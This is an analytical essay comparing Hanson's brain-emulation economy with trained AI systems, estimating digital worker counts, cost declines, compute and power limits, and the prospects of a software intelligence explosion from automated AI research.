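A hundredfold increase averages more than 30 per cent a year if it takes less than about 17 years, and an eightfold increase does so if it takes less than about eight years. Steady automation would also concentrate growth near the end, because the last tasks to be automated hold back all the others.

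The figures in the table are upper limits. *GATE* also allows for the extreme case in which displaced workers cannot change jobs, which shrinks the hundredfold increase to tenfold. The usual estimates of σ, from 0.45 to 0.87, measure how easily machines substitute for workers in general, but substitution between individual tasks could be harder.

Davidson adds that firms would have an enormous incentive to automate the remaining tasks or reorganise work to avoid them. If some people insisted on human carers or priests, groups without that preference could still grow explosively. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, and thought that even a slow takeoff was unlikely to last more than 30 or 40 years. Jones and Tonetti's far slower forecast shows that the pace depends heavily on how long the hardest tasks take to automate.

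The modellers' reply also depends on hardware, since machines can supply tasks in almost unlimited quantities only if there are enough computers. If computing capacity has grown 2.6-fold a year since 2023, the pace Epoch AI recently reported, Erdil and Besiroglu's 100 million digital workers would now number at most about 1.8 billion. If each worker needs ten times as much computation as Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, the maximum falls to about 180 million, far too few to make nine-tenths of the world's work abundant.

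## What changes when a mind is trained instead of scanned

Besides its growth equations, Hanson's scenario depends on how an em is created and on how little its owner can change it afterwards. Trained AI systems differ in both respects. The table lists the em model's assumptions and how well each one holds for trained systems.

| What the em model assumes | What happens with learned AI systems | Result |
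|---|---|---|
| Owners can copy a skilled worker exactly | A trained model is also a file | Holds |
| If hardware arrives last, few copies can run at first | The computers that trained a model can run about a million copies | Fails |
| Each mind needs a roughly fixed amount of computation | The cost of a given ability falls several-fold a year | Fails |
| A copy can do the whole job | Systems do some tasks well and others not at all | Weakens |
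| The workforce grows in number, not in ability | Developers can improve every copy at once | Fails |
| Competition pushes wages down to the cost of computing | It does so one task at a time | Weakens |
| More workers need more chips and power | The same is true, though better software stretches existing chips | Holds |

### A million copies on the first day

A learned AI system consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the system performs well. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, a computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use, or about 2N operations for N parameters. In training, it does the same for every token of text and then spends about twice as much again on working out how to adjust the parameters. With D tokens of training text, the costs are therefore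 roughly

training = 6ND operations

running = 2N operations per token

In the time that training took, the same computers could produce 6ND / 2N = 3D tokens. The size of the model cancels out.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same computers can produce 90 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or a trillion a day. A copy that writes ten tokens a second produces 864,000 a day, so the developer can run nearly 1.2 million copies at once.

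Scanning a brain would be expensive, but much of the money would go on microscopes and staff, which cannot run ems afterwards. If hardware arrives last, few ems can run at first, which is why Sandberg expected a gentle takeoff in that case. This reasoning does not apply to trained minds, because a developer who has enough hardware to make the first copy already has enough to run a million more. The hardware overhang therefore no longer depends on software arriving late.

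The overhang is so large because these systems need far more experience than people do. Reading 30 trillion tokens at ten tokens a second would take about 95,000 years. If a system could learn its job from 30 years of reading at that speed, the computers needed to train it in 90 days could run only about 370 copies.

Larger models need more training data, which increases the overhang further. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman said that a model as large as a human brain should get many millions of years of education under the rule AI developers use to match data to model size. He expected that the computers used for a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars could run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds.

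A million copies of a trained model can't be counted as a million employees, because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day's work. Epoch AI tried two conversions in October 2025. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute or around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which makes a trillion tokens a day the work of about 4 million people. The second uses software tasks that take a person an hour, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, a trillion tokens a day is the work of between 125,000 and 1.25 million people.

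Chips also tend to run further below their rated speed when generating text than when training, partly because they have to keep fetching data from memory. If they reach 40 per cent of rated speed in training and 10 per cent when generating text, all these figures fall by three-quarters. The lowest is then about 31,000 full-time workers, which is still a large number to add in one day.

### Practice and longer thinking

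Developers now add a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model must write each attempt before learning from it, so each token of practice takes about 2N operations to produce and 6N to learn from. If the model learns from all G tokens of practice it writes, the same computers could later produce 3D + 4G tokens in the time training took. Adding 15 trillion tokens of practice to the earlier example raises that output from 90 trillion to 150 trillion tokens. Computers that could finish all this training in 90 days could run about 1.9 million copies.

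Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at length before they answer, which works in the opposite direction. According to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, these models become more accurate on many tasks as users spend more on running them. If a job that used to take 10,000 tokens now takes 100,000, the same computers finish a tenth as many jobs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) mentions an extreme case in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test.

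An em's owner can choose how fast it runs but not how much computation each thought takes. With a learned system, the user can set the amount of computation for each job. Computation per worker therefore has no single value, and estimates of the number of digital workers vary widely. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI in October 2025 was 7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by 10^15 operations per second, the figure that Hanson and others used for a brain, gives about 100,000.

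### The falling cost of an ability

Engineers can trim an em, but they have to end up with much the same person. Developers of learned systems can start again. They can train a small model to imitate a large one, or build a model that uses only some of its parts for each token. Customers will accept any replacement that does the work.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given test score fell, using models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying its lowest available price per token by the number of tokens it used on the test. Among the best-value models, the cost fell five- to tenfold a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming, though the programming data were limited.

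Part of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To isolate the effect of better software, the team looked at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to running costs because anyone can offer the models. After adjusting for hardware prices, they found efficiency had improved about threefold a year.

Later data suggest that prices fell even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They estimate that in January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model needed $0.30 per question to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about $0.0004 per question, roughly 725 times less.

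In Hanson's model, computers get only 1.4 times cheaper each year, so one year at the 13-fold rate equals more than seven years of his price trend. If software alone made every machine worker three times as efficient each year and his other values stayed the same, the economy would double about every five months instead of every 18.

Such a rate is unlikely to last as long as his formula requires. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of an ability falls 75-fold a year when the ability is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, the early fall consists partly of shrinking profits. A commenter, Nils Lehr, also pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, which makes prices an imperfect guide to costs.

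Someone using AI for real work also pays for failed attempts, for checking, and for a person to take responsibility for the result. Benchmarks leave out these costs, which probably fall more slowly than the price of a correct answer on a test.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their tests rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. If the cost of a frontier model's work rises fivefold in a year while the world's computing power triples, the amount of such work that all the chips can do falls by 40 per cent. Efficiency gains let developers run more copies of last year's model, but developers may prefer to use those gains for a better model.

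### Uneven skills

An em of a contract lawyer could negotiate, calm an anxious client and notice that a clause looks odd, because the lawyer could. A learned system may draft the contract faster than any lawyer but still be unable to handle the client. If it instantly does the tasks that fill 60 per cent of a lawyer's day, she can serve at most two and a half times as many clients, however many copies are running, because she still has to do the other 40 per cent herself.

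*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) separates two kinds of progress that the em model combines. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. Standard growth models add up all researchers as if they differed only in how much they produce. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and the same objection applies to many copies of a weak AI system.

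Shulman thinks numbers matter more. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that developers might match one human worker with thousands of calls to a weaker AI, for example by taking a majority vote among its answers. Whether this works depends on the task. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote among 101 answers is right about 98 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent accuracy, the vote is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so voting helps less in practice.

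Making many attempts helps most when the results are easy to check. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts at writing a program will probably succeed at least once in 300, and an automatic test can pick out the version that works. No such test exists for whether a client will regret a settlement. This difference helps explain why learned systems have advanced fastest in programming and mathematics.

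METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures progress on software and research tasks by a model's *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli puts the horizon's doubling time at four to seven months. METR's November 2026 report gives a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

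An em of an experienced programmer would start with a horizon of months or years, because the programmer has finished projects of that length. Learned systems are approaching that level quickly, but a 50 per cent success rate is too low for much unsupervised work. A project with ten stages, each with an even chance of success, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts if nobody corrected mistakes. A long horizon in programming also does not show that the same system can run a restaurant.

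Some people think language models are so similar to ems that the difference doesn't matter much. In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one reader called Hanson "shockingly prescient" and argued that models trained to imitate people could play the role of ems if they also had a way to practise skills missing from their training data. The post's author replied that models with today's limits would be weaker than ems, and that much stronger ones would probably contain parts quite unlike a language model. Progress in the three years since then partly supports both views. Practice has improved models a great deal, but unevenly, and no person has their mixture of strengths and weaknesses.

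Physical work is the largest gap. Shulman suggested that people could fill it at first by wearing headsets through which an AI tells them what to do with their hands. He thought moving things by hand might make up only about 10 per cent of work today, since even factory workers spend much of their time looking and deciding. If he is right, millions of office workers could move into manual jobs under AI direction, and a shortage of robots would delay growth less than one would expect from the number of manual jobs. This would work only if people accepted such jobs and an AI could teach a skill like plumbing through a headset.

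### One lesson for every copy

Once an em and its copy have lived apart for a year, they are two people with different memories. If one has learned tax law and the other Spanish, their owner has no obvious way to combine them. The owner can copy one and retire the other, or pay for each to learn what the other knows.

Developers of learned systems can train one model on records of what many copies did, then replace every copy with it. Epoch AI notes that millions of digital workers who shared what they learned could build up knowledge much faster than people do, and so quickly pick up skills they lack.

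The earlier formulas imply that learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as producing it, so training on everything the copies wrote in a day would occupy all their computers for three days. Training on the most useful hundredth would take about 43 minutes. Finding that hundredth is the difficult part, because somebody has to know which work went well. Customers may also refuse to let a developer train on their confidential records.

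In Shulman's 2008 example, millions of copies of the programmer Alice faced eviction when a new programming language replaced hers. The developer of a trained model would instead teach the existing model the new language, so there would be no displaced copies to resist. But the workforce would lack the variety that comes from employing many different people, and a flaw in an update would reach every copy on the same day.

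Developers can also use extra computing power to make each copy more capable. If they have 100 times as much for training and follow the usual practice of increasing model size and training data in equal proportion, both grow tenfold. The computers can then run ten times as many copies at launch as before, with each copy using ten times as much computation per token. In an em economy, 100 times the hardware would mean 100 times as many workers of the same ability.

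Shulman thought that using a larger model less often usually works better than using a smaller one more often, up to a point. He imagined large models working as researchers and managers, with many smaller ones doing simple tasks. He therefore treated the number of human-equivalent workers as a lower bound on what such a system could do. Hanson's formula has no term for ability above the human level, so it could underestimate growth even if its hardware figures were right.

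### Wages one task at a time

A learned system does not negotiate over pay, so Hanson's argument about willing copies and Caplan's about docile ones are irrelevant to the price of its work, which depends on the developer's profit margin.

Competition reduces that margin, much as rival families of ems would have reduced wages. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden drop in the price of models that scored between 40 and 60 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The price of open-weight models with similar scores did not drop this way, so developers of proprietary models had probably been charging well above cost. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best proprietary ones, so a developer cannot keep a high margin on an old ability for long.

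The gap between human and machine prices for single tasks is already large. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour of debugging by a software engineer cost $50 to $100, and that GPT-5, when it could do the same task, did it for $1 to $10. Anyone who did only such tasks would have to work for very little. Most engineers also decide what to build and deal with colleagues, and they may earn more once debugging is cheap. A worker's whole wage falls towards the cost of computing only when there are few tasks left that machines can't do.

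The rental price of chips gives a rough measure of how far away that is. Shulman calculated that a chip doing work worth $100 an hour would earn back its price of tens of thousands of dollars within a few weeks. In March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, a one-year rental of an H100 cost $2.35 an hour. In Hanson's model, a machine's rent and the wage for the same work become equal. If one H100 could fully replace a $100-an-hour professional, firms would rent H100s until higher rents or lower wages narrowed the gap between the two prices. The gap was still more than 40-fold in early 2026, so an H100 could not fully replace a skilled worker at that time.

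### How many copies today's chips could run

Learned systems still need chips and electricity, as ems would. Analysts measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million. *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI analysis, gives 20.2 million for the end of March.

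Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That is more than twice as fast as the stock of computers grows in Hanson's main example. Some companies' spending on computing has risen even faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

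What 20 million H100s could run depends on the kind of mind:

| Kind of mind | Basis of the estimate | Number that could run |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed em | 10,000 to 40,000 chips each | 500 to 2,000 |
| Mind that needs 10^15 operations per second | about one chip each | about 20 million |
| Digital worker based on GPT-5 | Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI, scaled up | about 300 million |

The last row assumes that every AI chip in the world runs only such workers, and it relies on Epoch AI's hugely uncertain estimate. It also counts only tasks that GPT-5 could do. Even so, the rows differ so much that the choice of mind matters more than several years of chip production.

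In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many AI agents could run in the next few years, based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They convert expected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 into chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once, counting an agent as one continuous session of a model that works on tasks by itself. The full study, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, gives 33 to 171 million agents using today's best models. Because these agents never stop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion people.

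In Tadepalli's model, if there are L human workers and AI supplies the equivalent of X more, AI has enough computing to do only a share X / (L + X) of all tasks as well as people could, even if it were able to do every task. Learning to do tasks beyond that share adds nothing, because the computing is spread too thinly and people have to go back to tasks that AI could do. Tadepalli applies this to AI research, but the same arithmetic works for the whole economy if each digital worker is as productive per hour as a person.

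The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. Adding 140 to 700 million AI workers would increase total labour by 4 to 20 per cent, and AIs would make up 4 to 17 per cent of the workforce. Even an AI that could do every job would therefore not transform the world economy until there were more chips or better software. If the models that need less computing power were good enough, AIs would make up about 70 per cent of the workforce and total labour would more than triple. Hardware is still a limit, as in Hanson's model, but reducing the computing power an adequate model needs can raise that limit a lot without any new chips.

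Power sets a similar limit. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. If capacity tripled two more times and chips became no more efficient, they would need 270 gigawatts, or roughly 8 per cent of the world's current electricity generation. Chips keep becoming more efficient, so the real figure should be lower. Developers are limited less by the world's total supply than by how quickly they can get that much power to particular sites.

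### What the economy shows so far

So far, AI's clearest effect on economic statistics comes from building data centres. Epoch AI calculates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 per cent of US output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent before the boom. Official statistics omit most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States, because other companies make its chips abroad. Epoch AI estimates that this omission has made reported US growth about 0.3 percentage points too low, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

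These numbers are large for one industry, but they measure what companies spend to prepare for digital workers and what Nvidia earns from selling the equipment. They are weak evidence of how much the digital workers produce. An economy on Hanson's path would double every 18 months, and a correction of 0.3 points does not bring the United States noticeably closer to that.

Revenue is a better test of whether there is enough work for the agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing available by the end of 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by then. Either demand will grow faster, or prices will fall and many agents will go unused. The second outcome seems quite likely because prices have been falling so fast, but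 it would not necessarily mean that the agents were useless.

In a survey of 1,106 employed adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, published in August 2026, one in five US workers said that AI now does tasks they once gave to a colleague or contractor. This is direct evidence that AI is substituting for human labour, but the figure doesn't measure job losses or how much work each person has shifted to AI. Someone who gives AI one small task a month counts the same as someone who has stopped using contractors.

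Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of which workers use AI. Bookkeepers, data-entry staff and others in the most exposed jobs used it for three times as many suitable tasks as people in less exposed jobs, but even they used only a fraction of what it could do in theory. The researchers thought AI might increase demand for some kinds of work. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but the low use is consistent with an economy in which chips are scarce and most jobs have changed little.

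Once they were cheap and legal, ems would probably spread through firms faster than learned systems. An em lawyer could take over her original's desk and clients and keep the same habits, so her employer would have to change almost nothing. To get the same value from a learned system, the firm has to work out which parts of the job to hand over, who will check the system's work and what the lawyer should do instead.

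## Whether limited computing power holds back AI that improves AI

If AI systems took over improving AI software, each advance would let the world's existing chips run more or better AI researchers, and the supply of new chips might hardly matter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the term *software intelligence explosion* for accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Shulman described a similar loop for ems in 2008, when no data existed to test it. Some data now exist for learned AI systems, and they pose the most serious challenge to the idea that hardware sets the pace of takeoff.

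### Why software might improve itself faster and faster

Forethought argues that if AI could do every part of AI research and development without people, progress would speed up immediately, because the computers available at that point could run far more copies of it than there are leading human researchers. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on two opposing effects. Better software makes the automated workforce larger or more capable, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.

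A parameter called r measures the balance between these effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and it plays the same role as k in the earlier model of em engineers. If r is 0.5, the next doubling of efficiency requires four times as much cumulative research, but the last doubling only doubled the number of researchers, so the next one takes twice as long. If r is 2, cumulative research has to grow by only 41 per cent, so with twice as many researchers the next doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long.

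This applies only when the researchers are software. A company with human researchers can have an r of 2 and still see steady progress, because better AI software does not create more people.

To estimate r, analysts divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, based on more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. Forethought also cites an informal analysis in which the cost of running models of equal quality halved about every 3.6 months. The training figure omits improvements developers make after the main stage of training, and the cost figure partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.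 Forethought settles on a halving time of six months for both training and running.

It then compares this with the growth of the research workforce and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. But the evidence varies a lot between fields. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image-recognition systems and every 25 days for a system that played the video game Dota. For about half of all classes of algorithm, inside and outside AI, efficiency on large problems barely improved over several decades.

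### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what might happen next. In their scenario, a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think at 30 times human speed, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The total amount of computing stays fixed. Software, S, improves at the rate

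dS/dt = a·R^λ·S^(1−β)

where a is a constant and research input R combines labour L with computing for experiments C:

R = L^α·C^(1−α)

The exponent λ measures how well research scales when more of it happens at once. A value of 0.5 corresponds to the square-root rule that Hanson defended in 2016. α measures how much labour contributes compared with computing, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Since L grows in proportion to S, r works out as

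r = λ·α / β

If λ and α are both 0.5, r is above 1 only when β is below 0.25. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before.

The table applies this formula to Davidson and Houlden's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. The other inputs are 0.5 for both λ and α, an assumed software efficiency doubling time of six months before automation, and Davidson and Houlden's median estimate that automation at first makes software progress eight times faster. The first doubling after automation therefore takes about three weeks. The calculation leaves out any limit on how good software can get.

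| r | Change in the length of each doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% longer | 31 months |
| 1.0 | none | 7.5 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 6.6 months |
| 3.6 | 12% shorter | 4.6 months |

Over a thousandfold gain, it hardly matters whether r is slightly above or below 1. The initial speed-up matters much more, and Davidson and Houlden think it could be anywhere from 2-fold to 32-fold. With r at 1, the thousandfold gain takes 30 months at the low end and less than two months at the high end. A one-off jump in speed could therefore be as disruptive as the accelerating progress that much of the debate is about.

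There is a limit to how efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude after automation, though they call this total massively uncertain. They estimate that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before AI learned as efficiently as a person does, and they expect better data and learning methods to raise efficiency beyond that.

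Their simulation lowers r by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency, until r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after five or six doublings, when software is about 45 times as efficient as at the start. So even with their central numbers, the accelerating phase is short, though progress remains very fast afterwards as it gradually slows.

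They measure the results in years of AI progress at the recent rate, with hardware and software together increasing effective compute about tenfold a year. They see about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would compress three or more such years into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress ten or more. Six such years would multiply effective compute by a million. By one estimate they cite, that could turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts into 30 million much more capable ones, each thinking four times as fast.

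The scenario includes no pause for people to understand new systems or check that they are safe. It also holds computing power constant, which makes the forecast too cautious, since companies would presumably keep buying chips. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

### Experiments need computers too

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training a model. A million automated researchers sharing the computers that once served a thousand people could think of far more experiments than they could run. Em engineers would face a similar constraint.

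How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Economists often describe such cases with this formula:

output = (a·L^ρ + (1−a)·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, K is computing for experiments and a is the weight on labour. ρ measures how easily labour and computing can replace each other. When ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the one Davidson and Houlden use for research input, in which adding labour can raise output without limit. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits output. If K then stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and output approaches (1−a)^(1/ρ).

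The table shows research output as a multiple of its starting level, with a = 0.5 and both inputs starting at 1. The middle column uses the 900-fold increase in labour from Davidson and Houlden's scenario.

| ρ | With 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 times | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 3.7 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

At a ρ of −1, an AI company that automates all of its research can at most double its research output until it gets more computers. Once labour is plentiful, output is a fixed multiple of computing power, K, and grows only as fast as K does, so hardware sets the pace again, much as in an em economy. At a ρ of −0.2 there is still a ceiling, but research could become ten times as productive without any more chips.

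Forethought replies that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a new training method needs half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind, so the effective value of K rises even though the number of chips does not. The same reply applies to training time. A final training run can take months, and a company that had to wait 90 days for each new generation could complete only four a year, but it could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. Three doublings of efficiency used this way would cut 90 days to about 11. Davidson and Houlden simulated a version in which part of the progress goes into faster training, and their main conclusions still held.

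This reply is good if small experiments are informative, but weaker if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. Developers have usually used efficiency gains to train better models rather than to repeat old experiments with less computing power. If they keep doing that, an experiment at the frontier may need as much computing power as ever.

### Why the estimates of substitution disagree

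In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily labour and computing can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research computing alike, the two looked like good substitutes. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, companies bought much more of it per researcher, as firms do when one input can easily replace another. That result implies a shortage of chips would not stop a software explosion.

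They then allowed for the growing size of the leading models by considering how many experiments a company could run near the frontier. Research computing grew enormously, but so did the computation needed for each experiment. Measured this way, labour and computing looked like strong complements, and companies had not substituted one for the other. If so, research would reach a limit soon after labour became abundant.

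The data cannot show which version is right, because the two versions differ on what counts as an experiment. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since researchers try many ideas on small models first and confirm only the most promising on large ones. Research labour also changed only modestly over the years covered, so the data are weak evidence about the effects of a 900-fold increase.

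### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Some improvements also complicate the estimates of r because they help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves almost nothing in a run of 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. In recent years, companies have applied new methods to ever larger runs, so part of the measured progress in software depended on having more hardware and would not occur if computing power stayed fixed.

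Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare new methods with old ones every few months, and their computing does not grow much in that time. In his example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times as many as it used the year before. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match that model, so software seems to have become 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale instead, they are 2.5 times as efficient.

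That correction reduces progress, measured as growth rates, by about a quarter. If the median estimate of 1.2 for r contained the same bias, the corrected value would be about 0.9, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. The central estimate is therefore close enough to 1 that an ordinary measurement problem could reverse the conclusion, though the numbers behind the correction are invented and do not show that r is below 1. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

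Small experiments also suggest slower progress than the headline figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of public methods and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, with up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made training about 44 times as efficient in six years. This is a doubling every 13 months, while Forethought assumes one every six months. Part of the difference could come from improvements that work only at larger scales, and part from methods that companies keep secret.

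The large share for data also matters because automated researchers could not produce some data, such as hospital records or the results of laboratory experiments, by reasoning alone. They could filter text and write practice problems, both of which take computing power.

### Has AI already sped up AI research?

Developers now use AI throughout their research, so the speed of their progress offers a direct test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusions.

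Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as evidence that extra research labour from AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. He says this rules out the strong view of some economists that labour makes little difference unless computing accelerates too. With a ρ of −1, the formula allows at most a doubling, even with unlimited labour.

It is much less informative about weaker bottlenecks. Doubling research output with fixed computing takes 4 times the labour if ρ is zero, 4.5 times if it is −0.2 and 5.8 times if it is −0.5. Nobody can measure the contribution of AI labour precisely enough to distinguish these cases, yet adding labour alone could raise output without limit in the first case, at most 32-fold in the second and at most 4-fold in the third. Davidson accepts that computing could still become a bottleneck later and considers this the most plausible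 form of the objection. He became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

Others doubt that AI labour caused the speed-up at all. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, includes a later comment on the METR assessment. In it, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and that AI agents were then too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Since each company had a single doubling, nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

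Davidson replies that if extra research labour from AI did not cause the faster progress, then each unit of research must have produced more progress than expected, which also makes an explosion more likely. But higher returns make an explosion more likely only if they last. Reasoning training may have been an unusually productive idea that the two companies adopted at different times, in which case it is weak evidence about the returns to the next idea.

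LessWrong commenter Grendel1209 (2026) notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's own records show its researchers using about ten times as many AI tokens as in July. Lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This is what we would expect if computing power limits experiments and AI mainly makes the surrounding work easier. There are other explanations, such as larger or better-chosen experiments, which a count would miss.

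The amount of code written is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code each day as before. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026 that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive. But a researcher who writes code twice as fast and then has to wait for a training run does not make discoveries twice as fast.

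### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

The most striking new data concern *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict a vast amount of text. *Loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1 tokens.

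*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives OpenAI's scores for 13 models on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits a trend to these scores but leaves out OpenAI's internal model. In that trend, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Each further improvement of this kind normally takes a larger multiple of computing than the last, so constant effort would have produced a slowdown.

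overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent pace, a model at 0.76 would be followed by one in that range within five or six months. At the old pace it would have taken about three years.

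Loss can fall because developers use more computing, better data or better methods, and the published values do not separate these. The fall in 2026 therefore does not show that AI has begun to improve AI or that chips no longer set the pace. OpenAI emphasises ideas in its own account. Pachocki regards progress in training better predictors as the key to understanding advances in AI, and, according to overfeed.news, the post describes an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as conceivable as soon as 2027. This forecast about future research does not explain the fall in 2026.

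On LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, when the trend changed, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply those ideas together and use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left enough time for a large training run, which outsiders think takes three to four months.

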